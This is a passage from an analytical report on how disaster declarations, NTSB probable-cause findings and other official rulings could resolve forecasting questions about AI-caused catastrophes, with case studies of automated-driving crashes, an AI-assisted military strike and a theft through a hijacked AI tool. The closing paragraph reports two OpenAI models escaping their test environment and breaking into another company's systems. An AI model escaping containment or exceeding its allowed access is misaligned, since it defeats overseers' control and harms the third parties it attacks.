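The definition covers some disasters that an AI system might cause but not others. Suppose an AI system shut down the power grid in several states for two weeks. A blackout is not a fire, flood or explosion, and one that began in software would not be a natural catastrophe, so under the reasoning in the Flint letter, a request for a declaration would probably be refused. If the same system opened the gates of a dam or blew up a chemical plant, the event would easily meet the definition, because the statute covers floods and explosions regardless of cause.

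A cyberattack could therefore qualify as a major disaster or not, depending on what it damaged. In *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023), FEMA expects some cyber incidents to have physical consequences that lead to a Stafford Act declaration. One of the document's training scenarios describes a water treatment plant that releases too much chlorine while its control system shows normal readings. That scenario resembles Flint and would probably bring an emergency declaration at most. The Congressional Research Service notes that a cyberattack or a sarin gas attack without a fire or explosion might not qualify as a major disaster, but adds that some people would argue that a gas release is a kind of explosion. A president who wanted to help could accept such an argument.

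A released pathogen is harder to classify, because an engineered virus is not obviously a natural catastrophe. But an epidemic that filled hospitals would look much like COVID-19, and governors would ask for aid long before investigators knew where the virus came from. The president would probably declare major disasters without settling its origin. A small, deliberate release might get no declaration, as with the anthrax letters.

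None of these declarations would establish that AI was to blame. The words "regardless of cause" make it easier for an AI-caused explosion to qualify, but they also mean the president does not need to find out the cause.

### The broader emergency declaration

An emergency declaration avoids many of these obstacles. The president can declare one on "any occasion or instance" when federal help is needed to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. There is no list of qualifying events, and FEMA doesn't apply its per-resident figure. A long blackout would clearly be eligible.

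A governor or tribal leader normally has to request an emergency declaration too, but the president can act alone when the federal government has the main responsibility for the response. Presidents had used this power only three times by 2019: for the Oklahoma City bombing, the attack on the Pentagon and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Trump used it for the whole country at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A president might well do the same if an AI disaster spread across many states at once.

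The disadvantage is that an emergency declaration does not require a catastrophe. Presidents have declared emergencies for Obama's 2009 inauguration and for a broken water main in Massachusetts. They declared 281 emergencies between 1990 and 2015, about 11 a year. They can also declare one before any harm has occurred, as the WHO can with a pandemic emergency.

Major disaster declarations are even more common. Trump made 96 between his return to office in January 2025 and October 29, 2026, or about one a week. A question about a catastrophe that counted any major disaster declaration would resolve Yes almost immediately, and that resolution would almost always be wrong. The question would need to tie the declaration to a particular event and add a separate measure of harm. It should also specify what happens if an emergency declaration comes first. After attacks in Oklahoma and Virginia,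 each state received an emergency declaration about a week before its major disaster declaration.

### Electoral politics and the approval rate

Two studies suggest that presidents of both parties favoured closely contested states when deciding on aid. The economists Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel found in 2003 that states politically important to the president had a higher rate of declarations. In 2011, the political scientist Andrew Reeves found that after the 1988 act, a closely contested state could expect about twice as many declarations as an uncompetitive one.

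The pattern appears to be different in Trump's second term, with states that already support him doing better. Lieb and Wildeman (2026), in *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats*, reported in July on an Associated Press analysis of FEMA data from 1989 onwards. By then Trump had approved about 65 requests for major disaster declarations and denied more than two dozen, a higher denial rate than any other president in the data. He had approved 80% of requests from Republican governors and about 60% from Democratic ones. The gap was wider between states he won in the 2024 presidential election, where he approved more than three-quarters of requests, and states he lost, where he approved less than half.

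A White House spokesperson, Abigail Jackson, said that there was "no politicization" of the decisions and that Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than earlier presidents did. Trump's first term offers some support for her denial, since he approved a larger share of requests from states that had voted against him. Approval rates also differed by governor's party under Obama, who in his second term approved 87% of requests from Democratic governors and 79% from Republican ones, but his approval rate was the same for states that had voted for and against him.

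E&E News' *It's three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding* gives more extreme approval rates for Trump's first 14 months back in office: 89% for Republican states and 23% for Democratic ones. It counted only states where one party held the governorship and both Senate seats, and its count ended earlier. A forecaster could start from 60% or 23% for a request from a Democratic governor, depending on which definition of a Democratic state they used.

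Neither set of approval rates adjusts for the strength of the requests. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under Obama, told News From The States that many of the rejected requests were for aid after snow. If Democratic states asked more often for aid that is hard to get, part of the gap would not reflect political bias.

That explanation works less well for requests that met FEMA's own standards. In July 2026 Trump refused aid to Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Rhode Island for a February snowstorm, although all four states had passed the damage threshold, according to the Revolving Door Project. *FEMA Said Yes To Dem-State Disaster Requests. Trump Killed Them Anyway*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, summarises a Politico investigation, based on emails and state documents, which found that he had overruled his own agencies. Maryland's Democratic governor was twice refused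 aid for floods in May 2025. *Some communities are enduring unprecedented long waits on federal disaster requests* (Aoun Angueira, 2026) reports that FEMA had assessed more than $33 million of damage there. Maryland's threshold was about $12 million.

Two requests from Illinois show how quickly a good statistical guide can fail. To assess requests for household aid, FEMA compares the damage with the wealth of the affected area. It began calculating this ratio in 2019, and before the Illinois requests, presidents had approved every request with a ratio above 12.5. Storms around Chicago in the summer of 2025 produced ratios of 39 and 71, the latter the highest on record, but Trump refused both requests that October. A forecaster relying on the earlier approvals would have been almost certain that he would approve them.

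Politics probably matters less for the largest disasters. Most requests follow moderate storms and floods, and a president can refuse them without drawing much national attention. After flash floods killed many people in Texas in July 2025, Trump approved the state's request in one day. Texas has a Republican governor and voted for Trump, so the approval does not show what he would do for a Democratic state. Still, any president would find it hard to refuse aid after a flood that killed 10,000 people. But if an AI-caused blackout killed as many, the narrow definition would give a reluctant president a legal reason to refuse.

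### Longer waits for a decision

Presidents have also become slower. The table gives the Associated Press figures for the time between a request and its approval.

| Presidents | Average wait | Approvals that took at least a month |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama | Less than two weeks | Fewer than 10% |
| Trump's first term and Biden | About three weeks | About a quarter |
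| Trump's second term, to July 2026 | About a month and a half | 70% |

Trump is responsible for only part of the change. In *Presidents are taking longer to approve disaster aid, AP analysis finds*, Lieb, Bates and colleagues (2025) showed that waits had been growing under both parties, and Biden averaged 26 days in his last year. People familiar with FEMA told them that damage assessments had become more complex and climate change had made disasters more frequent and severe. Trump's average was almost 34 days when they wrote in September 2025, so it rose considerably over the next ten months.

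These averages understate the lag that matters for a forecasting question. They are measured from the date of the request, but a state may need weeks to inspect the damage before it asks. An ice storm hit Michigan in late March 2025, and the governor asked for a declaration on May 16. Trump approved it on July 22, nearly four months after the storm. The averages also cover only approved requests, so they leave out those still waiting for a decision.

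Trump tends to decide requests in batches. He approved 11 in early September 2026 and nine on October 7, and some of those had waited more than six weeks. If a resolution deadline fell a few days before a batch, several requests that were later approved could count as No. The Pueblo of Acoma waited 251 days, including an appeal, so a deadline about a year after the event window closes would include nearly all declarations under current practice.

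### Changes to the criteria and the published data

The criteria for a declaration may be different by 2028. Trump has suggested dissolving FEMA, and a council he appointed to review the agency published its recommendations on May 7, 2026. It proposed revised criteria under which states, territories and tribes would first have to spend a minimum amount each year. It also proposed cutting the federal share of disaster costs from at least 75% to 50%, which would require Congress to change the law. Lieb and Wildeman report that the proposals could reduce the number of declarations, so a future drop in declarations could reflect stricter rules rather than fewer disasters.

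On October 30, 2026, FEMA also stopped listing pending requests in its daily operations briefing. The list had appeared since at least 2012, and reporters and researchers used it to follow how presidents handled requests. According to Inland News Today's *Trump administration stops disclosing disaster aid requests* (2026), which condenses a Politico report, FEMA describes the change as an update to focus on monitoring incidents and supporting disaster operations. Michael Coen, a former FEMA chief of staff, called the briefing "the definitive tracker" of state requests. Governors sometimes announce their requests, but tribes and territories rarely do.

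Declarations themselves are still public, because the government announces them in the Federal Register and FEMA keeps a database of them. But the change makes coverage harder to estimate, since an approval rate requires a count of requests as well as approvals. The data were already limited. Putterman (2026), in *Under Trump, more FEMA disaster assistance applications are in limbo for longer*, could not establish whether the backlog of requests in January 2026 was the largest in FEMA's history, because no public database allowed the comparison. A forecasting question about the size of that backlog would now lack its most obvious source.

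Publication can lag behind the decision too. Trump approved declarations for seven states on April 7, 2026, and FEMA released the news four days later. In between, Hawaii's governor announced an approval that was not among the seven. After Hurricane Katrina, the Federal Register notice appeared on September 12, 2005, two weeks after the storm struck Louisiana. Question writers should specify whether the date of the president's decision or of publication counts, and whether a governor's announcement is enough.

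### How a major disaster declaration scores on the eight checks

These scores are for a question about an AI catastrophe in the United States.

| Check | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal meaning | Poor | Excludes many human-caused harms, includes ordinary storms and requires no finding of cause |
| Need for a request | Poor | A governor or tribal leader must ask |
| Who decides | Poor | The president alone, who can ignore FEMA's damage figure and advice |
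| Time taken | Mixed | From the same day to more than eight months, with growing average waits |
| Revision or appeal | Mixed | Some refusals become approvals on appeal, but courts are unlikely to intervene |
| Publication | Mixed | Declarations are public, but requests and refusals are harder to trace since October 30, 2026 |
| Survival of the body | Fairly good | The power belongs to the president, so it could outlast FEMA, but the criteria may change |
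| Incentives | Poor | A declaration costs federal money and can reward or punish voters |

Using an emergency declaration instead would raise the first two scores slightly, because more kinds of harm qualify and the president can sometimes act without a request. The president would have the same discretion and incentives, and an event no more severe than a broken water main could qualify.

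## NTSB probable-cause findings: the nearest model for deciding whether AI was to blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has already had to decide how far software was responsible for a death. It investigated three fatal crashes between 2016 and 2018 in which an automated system was driving, and in one it listed the software's steering as part of the probable cause. Unlike the other three designations, a probable-cause finding mainly explains why an event happened. But after a major accident the Board usually names several causes, and it has no power to investigate disasters unconnected with transport.

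### Accidents the Board must take and accidents it may take

Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Board to investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft, including a collision with a military one. It must also investigate major marine casualties, most fatal railroad accidents, and pipeline accidents that kill someone or cause serious damage, but it chooses which highway crashes to investigate.

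All of the NTSB's findings on automated cars therefore come from crashes it chose to investigate. According to its *The Investigative Process*, the agency investigates about 60 accidents a year outside aviation, while around 40,000 people a year die on US roads. A forecaster can't count on a finding about any particular fatal crash, even one in which software was driving, although a crash that killed hundreds would almost certainly get one.

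A legal duty to investigate doesn't guarantee a finding either. An appendix to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists required pipeline and railroad investigations that the agency did not complete.

The Board may also investigate any other accident it considers catastrophic, but only if the accident is related to transporting people or property. It would have to investigate if an AI system sent false instructions to two airliners and they collided, but it would have no role if the same system poisoned a city's water supply.

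The NTSB also may not determine a probable cause when a crash is deliberate. If the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, finds signs of an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead. The Board may continue its own work, but it did not determine a probable cause for any of the four flights hijacked on September 11, 2001. A forecasting question that relied on the NTSB for the cause of that disaster, the deadliest in US aviation history, would never have been resolved. The same could happen if someone used an AI system to crash an aircraft on purpose.

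### From the collision to the vote

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The investigation took two days less than a year.

| Date | Step | Days after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| January 30, 2025 | Investigators travel to the scene | 1 |
| March 11, 2025 | Preliminary report and two urgent recommendations | 41 |
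| July 30 to August 1, 2025 | Public hearing | 182 to 184 |
| January 27, 2026 | Board adopts the findings, probable cause and recommendations | 363 |
| February 3, 2026 | Two members file separate statements | 370 |

The NTSB has only a few hundred employees, so it borrows expertise through its party system. It invites companies, unions and government agencies to join an investigation as parties, and their specialists work under its direction. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control, joins automatically in aviation cases. The NTSB chooses the others and excludes anyone in a legal or litigation role. The Washington investigation had 13 parties, including the FAA, the Army, the airline and the helicopter's manufacturer.

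The parties help gather facts and check the factual reports for accuracy. They don't take part in the analysis, although they can submit proposed findings of cause. Other government agencies can't take part in the decision on probable cause either. This matters when the agency that wrote the rules may be at fault, as the FAA was in this case.

About a month after an accident, the NTSB publishes a preliminary report that gives the early facts but no probable cause. In the Washington case, it issued two urgent recommendations the same day as the report because it had found that the distance between helicopters and landing aircraft posed an "intolerable risk". The Board did not rule on why the aircraft collided until ten months later, but someone could easily have mistaken the earlier finding for that ruling.

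Meanwhile, evidence accumulates in a public docket. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public docket* requires it to include the facts of the accident and the parties' proposed findings. The Washington docket runs to more than 19,000 pages, so forecasters could read much of the evidence before the vote, but not the draft report. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Transportation* (2015) describes a request from Boeing to let parties see draft reports, as international practice allows. The agency declined to add this to its rules. For a prediction market, this means that fewer people outside the agency know what finding the staff have proposed.

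Members then discuss the draft and vote at a public meeting. Homendy (2026), the Board's chair, said at the Washington meeting that members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time. Parties and victims' relatives may attend but can't address the members. Most accidents don't get such a meeting, because an office director can approve a report on the Board's behalf. A forecasting question that required a Board vote would exclude those findings.

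Members can dissent in writing, sometimes on the very point that would decide a forecasting question. When the Board ruled in 2010 on the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, which killed 50 people, its chair, Deborah Hersman, wanted to list pilot fatigue as a contributing factor, but her two colleagues outvoted her. A question about whether the Board would blame fatigue would have resolved No by one vote, although all three members had the same evidence. In the Washington case, Homendy and another member, Todd Inman, filed concurring statements.

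### Eight causes of one collision

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes eight failures as causal, if each is counted separately.

| Who | What the Board called causal |
|---|---|
| FAA | Placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach; failing to review routes and data regularly; failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision |
| Air traffic system | Relying too much on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft |
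| Helicopter crew | Failing to keep effective visual separation from the jet |
| Control tower | Losing awareness of the situation under a heavy workload; lacking a process for assessing risks as they arose |
| Army | Failing to make sure pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be |

The Board added five contributing factors, including an unsustainable rate of arrivals at the airport and the limits of the collision alerts on both aircraft. The count of eight is arguable, because the sentence about the control tower can be read as describing one failure with two explanations, which would make the total seven.

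Suppose a forecasting question had been "Will the NTSB find that an error by the helicopter crew was the cause of the collision?" Traders could argue for Yes because the Board called the crew's failure causal, or for No because it named seven other causes. If a multiple-choice question had listed the FAA, the Army, the crew and the tower, all four answers would have been correct.

News reports would not have settled the matter. The aviation news site AVweb's *NTSB* reported that the crash resulted "primarily" from the position of the helicopter route, while Michigan Public's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C* (2026) reported that the Board had not identified a single cause. The probable cause begins with the helicopter route, but it doesn't rank the failures or use the word "primarily". Even the NTSB's press release, *Systemic Failures Led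 to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), describes failures by the FAA and the Army as having "contributed to" the collision, although the formal finding calls several of them causal.

A reader who knows only the term "probable cause" could reasonably expect one cause. In 2015 the pilots' union suggested a partial remedy, urging the NTSB to write "probable cause(s)" in its rules, but the agency kept the singular.

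Numbers need the same care, because the agency's own counts of the findings differ. The final report contains 74 new findings and repeats two earlier ones, for a total of 76. *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) gives 75. The 50 new recommendations are less confusing, although the report also reprints the two urgent ones from March 2025.

Homendy's statement on the Washington report raises a deeper problem for questions about AI, because she argued that human error in a complex system is a consequence of earlier failures and not a cause. Her example was SpaceShipTwo, an experimental spacecraft built by Scaled Composites that broke up during a test flight in 2014. The Board found that the probable cause was the company's failure to protect against a single error leading to catastrophe, and did not cite the human error involved.

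A Board that reasoned this way about AI might treat a model's fatal decision as a symptom too. It could name the developer's poor testing or the operator's choice to rely on the model as the cause, and mention the model itself only briefly. That would be sensible for preventing the next accident, but a question asking whether "AI caused" the disaster could then resolve No even though everyone agreed on what the model had done.

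### Why the report stays out of damages suits

The U.S. Code bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. *Nature of investigation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that an investigation does not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

The rule makes it less risky for companies to be candid. The people who best understand a failed system often work for the company that built it. If a jury could hear the Board's conclusion that the system caused the deaths, the company's lawyers would have a strong reason to limit what its engineers told investigators. The rule also relieves some of the pressure on Board members, who can name a cause without deciding who will pay damages.

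The protection has a large gap. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, the Board's report includes its findings and probable cause, but courts may admit the investigators' factual reports. The rule keeps the Board's interpretation from the jury but leaves much of the evidence available, so an AI developer that handed over damaging logs could still face them in court.

Companies may also want to defend themselves in public before the Board has ruled. After a Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the company published information about the crash that pointed to the driver's inattention. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation but still completed it, and found that Tesla's software was part of the cause.

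### Three crashes with automated driving

The first of the three crashes happened near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016. A Tesla using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, hit a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot was not designed to recognise crossing traffic and did not slow down. During the 37 minutes that the driver had used Autopilot, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

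The Board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods and to use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, had closed its own inquiry eight months earlier without identifying a defect. The two results are compatible because a system can work as intended and its design can still contribute to a crash.

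An Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, as she walked a bicycle across a road. The vehicle was driving itself, with an operator on board to take over if necessary. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It changed its classification several times and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also programmed the system to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid false alarms.

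The Board nevertheless found that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of watching the road and the automated system. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which the Board attributed to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The report describes the software's mistakes in detail, but the Board did not list any of them as a cause or contributing factor.

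Five days later, in Mountain View, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into a concrete highway divider, killing the driver. In its probable-cause finding, the Board first cited Autopilot for steering the car into the area beside the divider because of "system limitations". It then cited the driver's failure to respond, because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The Board listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's attention as a contributing factor. It separately blamed the severity of his injuries on a damaged crash barrier that California's authorities had not repaired.

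The table shows how these findings would have resolved two possible questions: whether AI was the primary cause, and whether the Board named the AI system in the probable cause or the contributing factors.

| | Williston | Tempe | Mountain View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or operator | Probable cause, with the truck driver | Probable cause | Probable cause, after the software |
| Company | Not named directly, though its design contributed | Contributing factor | Not named directly, though its driver monitoring contributed |
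| Software | Design is a contributing factor | No failure named | Probable cause |
| "AI was the primary cause" | No | No | Disputed |
| "Named in the probable cause or contributing factors" | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

The first question would have produced no clear Yes. In Mountain View, the wording of the finding supports both sides. A trader arguing for Yes could point out that the Board listed the software first and that the car would not have left its lane without it. Another trader could reply that the Board joined the software's steering and the driver's inaction with "and", without calling either one primary.

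The second question works better because the Board doesn't have to rank anything, but it still fails in the Tempe case. The probable cause mentions the "automated driving system" only as something the operator should have been watching, so a literal reading would resolve the question Yes when the sensible answer is No. To avoid this, the question would have to require that the Board name an action, failure or design flaw of the system.

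Of the three systems, Uber's had the most responsibility for driving, yet it is the only one whose software the Board left out of the causes. This seems to be because Uber had employed the operator to catch the software's mistakes, so the Board treated her failure to do so as the cause. Carlini's forecasting question similarly places responsibility on an engineer who approves a bridge that an AI designed badly. The share of findings that name software as a cause could therefore rise as companies remove human supervisors, even if the software improves.

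Other authorities would not have given a clearer answer about the software. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. Tesla settled with the Mountain View driver's family in 2024, before a jury could rule.

### When others reject the finding

Egypt disputed the NTSB's finding on what caused the crash of EgyptAir flight 990. The plane was flying from New York to Cairo on October 31, 1999, when it dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt had the right to lead the investigation because the plane had crashed in international waters, but it asked the NTSB to do so.

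In 2002 the Board found that the relief first officer's movements of the flight controls had caused the crash, but it did not determine why he had made them. The Board's evidence was that he was alone in the cockpit when the dive began, and that he did not help when the captain returned and tried to pull up. The two halves of the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, then moved in opposite directions. This suggested to the Board that one pilot was pulling back while the other pushed forward.

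Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected this account. It argued that the officer had no reason to crash the plane and that a mechanical fault in the elevator controls could explain the dive. It cited damaged parts from the right elevator's control system. The Board replied that it had tested possible elevator failures and found none that matched the recorded flight. It also found that the crew could have recovered from the failures it examined.

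The Board's case is stronger, because the Egyptian explanation does not account for the flight data. But a forecasting question that relied on a finding by "the official investigation" could have been hard to resolve, because the two governments disagreed. The Board also found that the officer's actions caused the crash but left open the most controversial question, whether he intended it. An investigation into an AI disaster might similarly find that a model's actions caused the deaths without establishing why the model took them. A question about whether a "misaligned" AI was responsible would then have no official answer.

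Anyone with a direct interest in an investigation can petition the Board to reconsider its findings. The petition must present new evidence or show that the findings are wrong, according to the legal site FindLaw. In 2013 a group that included former investigators filed a petition about TWA flight 800, which had exploded off New York in 1996. The Board had concluded that fuel vapour in a tank exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. The petitioners argued that radar data indicated an explosion outside the plane. The Board rejected the petition in 2014 because it did not show that the original findings were incorrect.

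Other petitions succeed. The Board changed its findings and probable cause for the 2018 crash of a Cessna Citation in Indiana, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes articles by law firms. The Board had originally blamed an automatic device on the left wing, meant to reduce the load on the wing in turbulence. After the device's manufacturer petitioned, the Board ruled that the evidence did not show why the plane had begun to roll. A question asking whether an automated system had caused the crash would have resolved Yes under the first ruling and No under the second.

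Losing petitioners can't appeal to a court. In *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board*, a case about a 2006 Indiana crash that killed five people, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that it could not review the Board's reports or its refusal to reconsider them. The lack of court review makes a reversal less likely, but the Board can change a finding at any time because it never officially closes an investigation.

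### How long a finding takes

The NTSB tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months. The table gives the record for eight prominent accidents, which are not a random sample.

| Accident | Date | Finding adopted | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWA flight 800 | July 1996 | August 2000 | 49 |
| EgyptAir flight 990 | October 1999 | March 2002 | 28 |
| Williston | May 2016 | September 2017 | 16 |
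| Tempe | March 2018 | November 2019 | 20 |
| Mountain View | March 2018 | February 2020 | 23 |
| Alaska Airlines flight 1282, which lost a door plug in flight | January 2024 | June 2025 | 17 |
| Collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge after a ship hit it | March 2024 | November 2025 | 20 |
| Washington midair collision | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |

The median time from accident to finding is 20 months. Only the Washington finding came within one year of the accident, with two days to spare. Six of the eight came within two years, and seven within three. For a question about an AI-caused transport disaster, a reasonable minimum deadline is three years after the event window ends.

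Since 2024, the law has required the Board to explain the delay to two congressional committees if a report takes more than two years, and to update them every 90 days until the report is finished. This puts some pressure on the Board, but it faces no penalty for taking longer.

The Washington investigation is a poor guide to how long investigations normally take. Inman wrote that staff had been told to finish on an expedited timeline, and the vote came two days before the accident's first anniversary. The agency had also worked through a long government shutdown. An equally prominent AI disaster might get the same priority, but investigators would need to understand how the model had behaved as well as what the vehicle had done.

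### Fewer members and fewer staff

The Board has five seats, and the president nominates its members. In May 2025, President Trump removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, who sued to get his position back. The law allows removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If presidents can remove members without showing any of these, members have less protection when they vote on a politically sensitive probable cause.

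Only three members signed the Washington report, the minimum for a quorum. An NTSB (2026) news release from the following month names a fourth, Tom Chapman. With four members, two departures would have left the Board without a quorum, and a tie vote could have kept a disputed cause out of a report.

The agency is also losing staff. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that departures and a federal hiring freeze reduced the number of employees from 445 in fiscal year 2024 to 416 at the end of September 2025, and that the agency expected more to leave. Output had not fallen by the end of 2025, when the agency had adopted 1,436 reports, 18% more than the year before. But many of the investigations behind those reports began when the agency had more staff, so any slowdown might appear later.

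The same document lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that have made accidents harder to investigate. In June 2026, the Board began investigating a fatal Tesla crash in Texas. If it meets its usual target, it will publish a finding between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A question about that finding with a deadline at the end of 2026 would almost certainly resolve No, whatever caused the crash.

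### How a probable-cause finding scores on the eight checks

These scores are for a question about whether an AI system caused a transport disaster in the United States.

| Check | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal meaning | Fairly good | Directly concerns cause, but usually lists several and sets no minimum harm |
| Need for a request | Good | The Board acts on its own, though it can choose not to investigate a highway crash |
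| Who decides | Fairly good | Up to five members vote on a draft by specialist staff |
| Time taken | Mixed | Usually 12 to 24 months, but sometimes more than four years |
| Revision or appeal | Mixed | Courts can't review a finding, but the Board can change it years later |
| Publication | Good | A formal statement in a public report, with the evidence in a docket |
| Survival of the body | Fairly good | Founded in 1967 and independent of the Department of Transportation since the 1970s, but short of members and losing staff |
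| Incentives | Fairly good | The Board doesn't regulate or pay anyone, but it campaigns for its own recommendations |

The last score would be higher if the Board had no stake in its earlier advice. One contributing factor in the Washington case was the FAA's failure to carry out previous NTSB recommendations, including one on collision-warning technology. This criticism may well be fair, but it also strengthens the Board's case for the technology. Inman supported the findings but warned that the equipment was not ready for every commercial aircraft.

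Most of these scores are irrelevant to an AI catastrophe outside transport, because the Board would never make a finding. Coverage would be zero for a failed power grid, a collapse of the payments system or an engineered virus, and a No resolution would not be evidence about whether AI was responsible.

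## Which existing bodies could rule on an AI catastrophe today

Three events in 2026 had an AI system among their causes and fell outside the NTSB's remit. Missiles killed about 120 children at a school in Iran, hackers stole $6.3 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, and two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. By early December, no public authority had determined how far AI was responsible for any of these events. Several official bodies now deal with AI, but most assess whether a model is dangerous, and none is responsible for determining what caused a disaster.

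### The strike on the school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The US military was choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence data and recommends sites to attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, and the highest, in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), is more than 170. All of them exceed the 100 deaths required by Manifold's question about a $1 billion AI incident, so any dispute would be about the AI's role.

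*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven, which had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day, and some staff at US Central Command trusted the system's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

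Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a person made the final call, but he was giving his own opinion, not the findings of an inquiry.

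These accounts could all be true. The record was out of date before Maven used it, Maven recommended the site, and a person probably approved the attack. Under Manifold's but-for test, the AI made the difference if a slower process would have given someone time to notice the children, but not if staff working by hand from the same records would have chosen the school anyway. Only an investigator with access to the targeting files could say which is more likely.

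A United Nations fact-finding mission did publish a ruling on September 17. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The finding is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. It also concerns a state's responsibility for a crime that an armed force can commit with or without AI, so it would not resolve a question about the software. A question writer also could not count on a similar mission for a strike elsewhere, because the UN Human Rights Council set this one up in 2022 specifically to investigate Iran.

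The Pentagon has the evidence, but it is investigating its own forces. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers called for the findings on July 13, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a Pentagon plan to withhold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by November 26, which was 271 days after the strike.

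An earlier case suggests that it may never do so. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two farm labourers and tore off a third man's arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

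Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate of coverage. With a uniform prior, zero published findings in two cases gives a 95% interval of 1% to 71%. The Minab report may still be published, but it may contain little about the AI. O'Connor recalls that when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, investigators blamed the errors of an overwhelmed crew. A finding that Central Command staff were overconfident would resemble the NTSB's ruling on the Uber crash in Tempe, which blamed the operator and did not list the software as a cause.

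### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI soon blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor group, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). It had also acted quickly in February 2025, when it named the same group five days after a theft of about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. But identifying who stole the money does not establish how much the theft depended on AI.

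Binance investigated the second question itself and found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool, as Futurism reported in November. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

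The two accounts agree on the main facts but don't settle how a forecasting question should resolve. If the thieves could not have got in without the tool, the tool was a but-for cause of a loss six times Manifold's threshold. But people planned the theft and chose the target, and Manifold's creator has said that comparable campaigns don't count when AI is merely a tool. Some traders would also argue that a theft moves money without destroying it. The FBI's statement would not help settle these points, and Binance has an obvious interest in how its customers understand the loss.

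### The models that left their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. The fullest official response came from Congress. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". Lieu, a California Democrat, treated it as evidence that developers need mandatory safeguards and warned that powerful AI systems can "go rogue".

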